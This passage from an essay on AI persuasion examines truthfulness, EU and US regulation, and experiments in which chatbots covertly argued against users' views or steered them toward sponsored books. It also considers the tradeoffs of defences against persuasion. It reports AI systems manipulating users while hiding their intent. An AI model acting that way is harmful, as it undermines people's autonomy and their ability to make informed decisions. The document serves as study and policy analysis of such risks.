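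Burtell and Woodside thought truthful AI was a promising approach. They distinguished narrowly truthful systems, which avoid stating falsehoods, from broadly truthful ones, which also avoid misleading people with true statements. Broad truthfulness is more useful but much harder to achieve. In later experiments, making up information did not make AI more persuasive, which suggests that narrow truthfulness is a weaker defence against persuasion in general than it had seemed. It could still help against false reassurance, which often depends on false claims. It would do little to protect people's values from being changed, since a system can say "you should care less about who governs" without stating a falsehood.

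### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A gradual change in values would be hard to fit under these conditions, because there may be no single decision to point to and the person may not feel harmed.

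The ban targets covert influence, which may be weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot argued against users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Such opportunities were rare, and after eight weeks users' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much.

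Salvi and colleagues' chatbot also had less influence when it had to hide its intent. The share of people choosing sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. So a company that wanted to change many people's opinions might have to do it openly, where regulators and customers could see it. But basic income is a narrow subject. An assistant promoting something broader, such as trust in AI, could find a chance to do so in almost any conversation.

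The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further than the ban in one respect. Companies that sign it must assess the risk that their models could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers, including the few officials whose willingness to act might matter most. The code helps explain why OpenAI's documents cover manipulation again.

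American proposals are less specific. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major bills in Congress, none of them law, that would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Their effect on manipulation would depend on what the new regulator chose to test. One, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but this might not cover a user whose own values had changed. Two bills from 2023 would have required labels on AI-generated content, but labels gave no protection in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment.

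Burtell and Woodside argued that a complete ban on persuasive AI would be impractical because almost anything can persuade. The Thai government, for example, supports restaurants abroad to improve the country's image. A ban would either cover most of AI or leave large loopholes. They also noted that American regulators ignore vague boasts such as "this is the best product ever" because customers don't take them seriously from an advertiser, but customers might believe the same words from an AI assistant they trusted.

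The remaining worry, that people can copy and share AI models, has grown. Laws and company policies apply to companies, but anyone can now download a small model that persuades about as well as some large ones.

### Staying open to good arguments

Any defence against bad arguments can also block good ones. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning weakens persuasion that helps people, such as a conversation that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory. In a hypothetical example, a person accepts 80% of the sound arguments they hear and 60% of the unsound ones. If a warning halves both figures, to 40% and 30%, the person is fooled half as often but is worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, because the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 20 points to 10. Guo and colleagues' training looks better by this standard, because people believed true claims as much as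 before, though its benefit was small.

Someone who replied to Dai suggested that most people may already use a cruder defense. Without filters they can trust, they ignore clever arguments and look at whether the speaker seems to be on their side. This works fairly well against strangers but would work badly against an AI companion that had spent two years becoming a friend.

Rejecting a sound argument is an easier mistake to correct than accepting an unsound one, because people may hear the sound argument again next year but may not want to reconsider one that has changed their values. This is a reason to delay acting on a surprising argument and discuss it with people who disagree, rather than refuse to hear it. Delay makes most sense for irreversible decisions, such as giving up the ability to switch off an AI system, though it is harder to maintain when a competitor isn't waiting.

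Refusing to listen can also be a moral failure. A filter that kept an eighteenth-century slave trader from reading abolitionist pamphlets would have protected his values as he wished. But whether the pamphlets threatened to corrupt his values depends on what he would have thought of them on informed reflection, and he could not have found that out without reading them.
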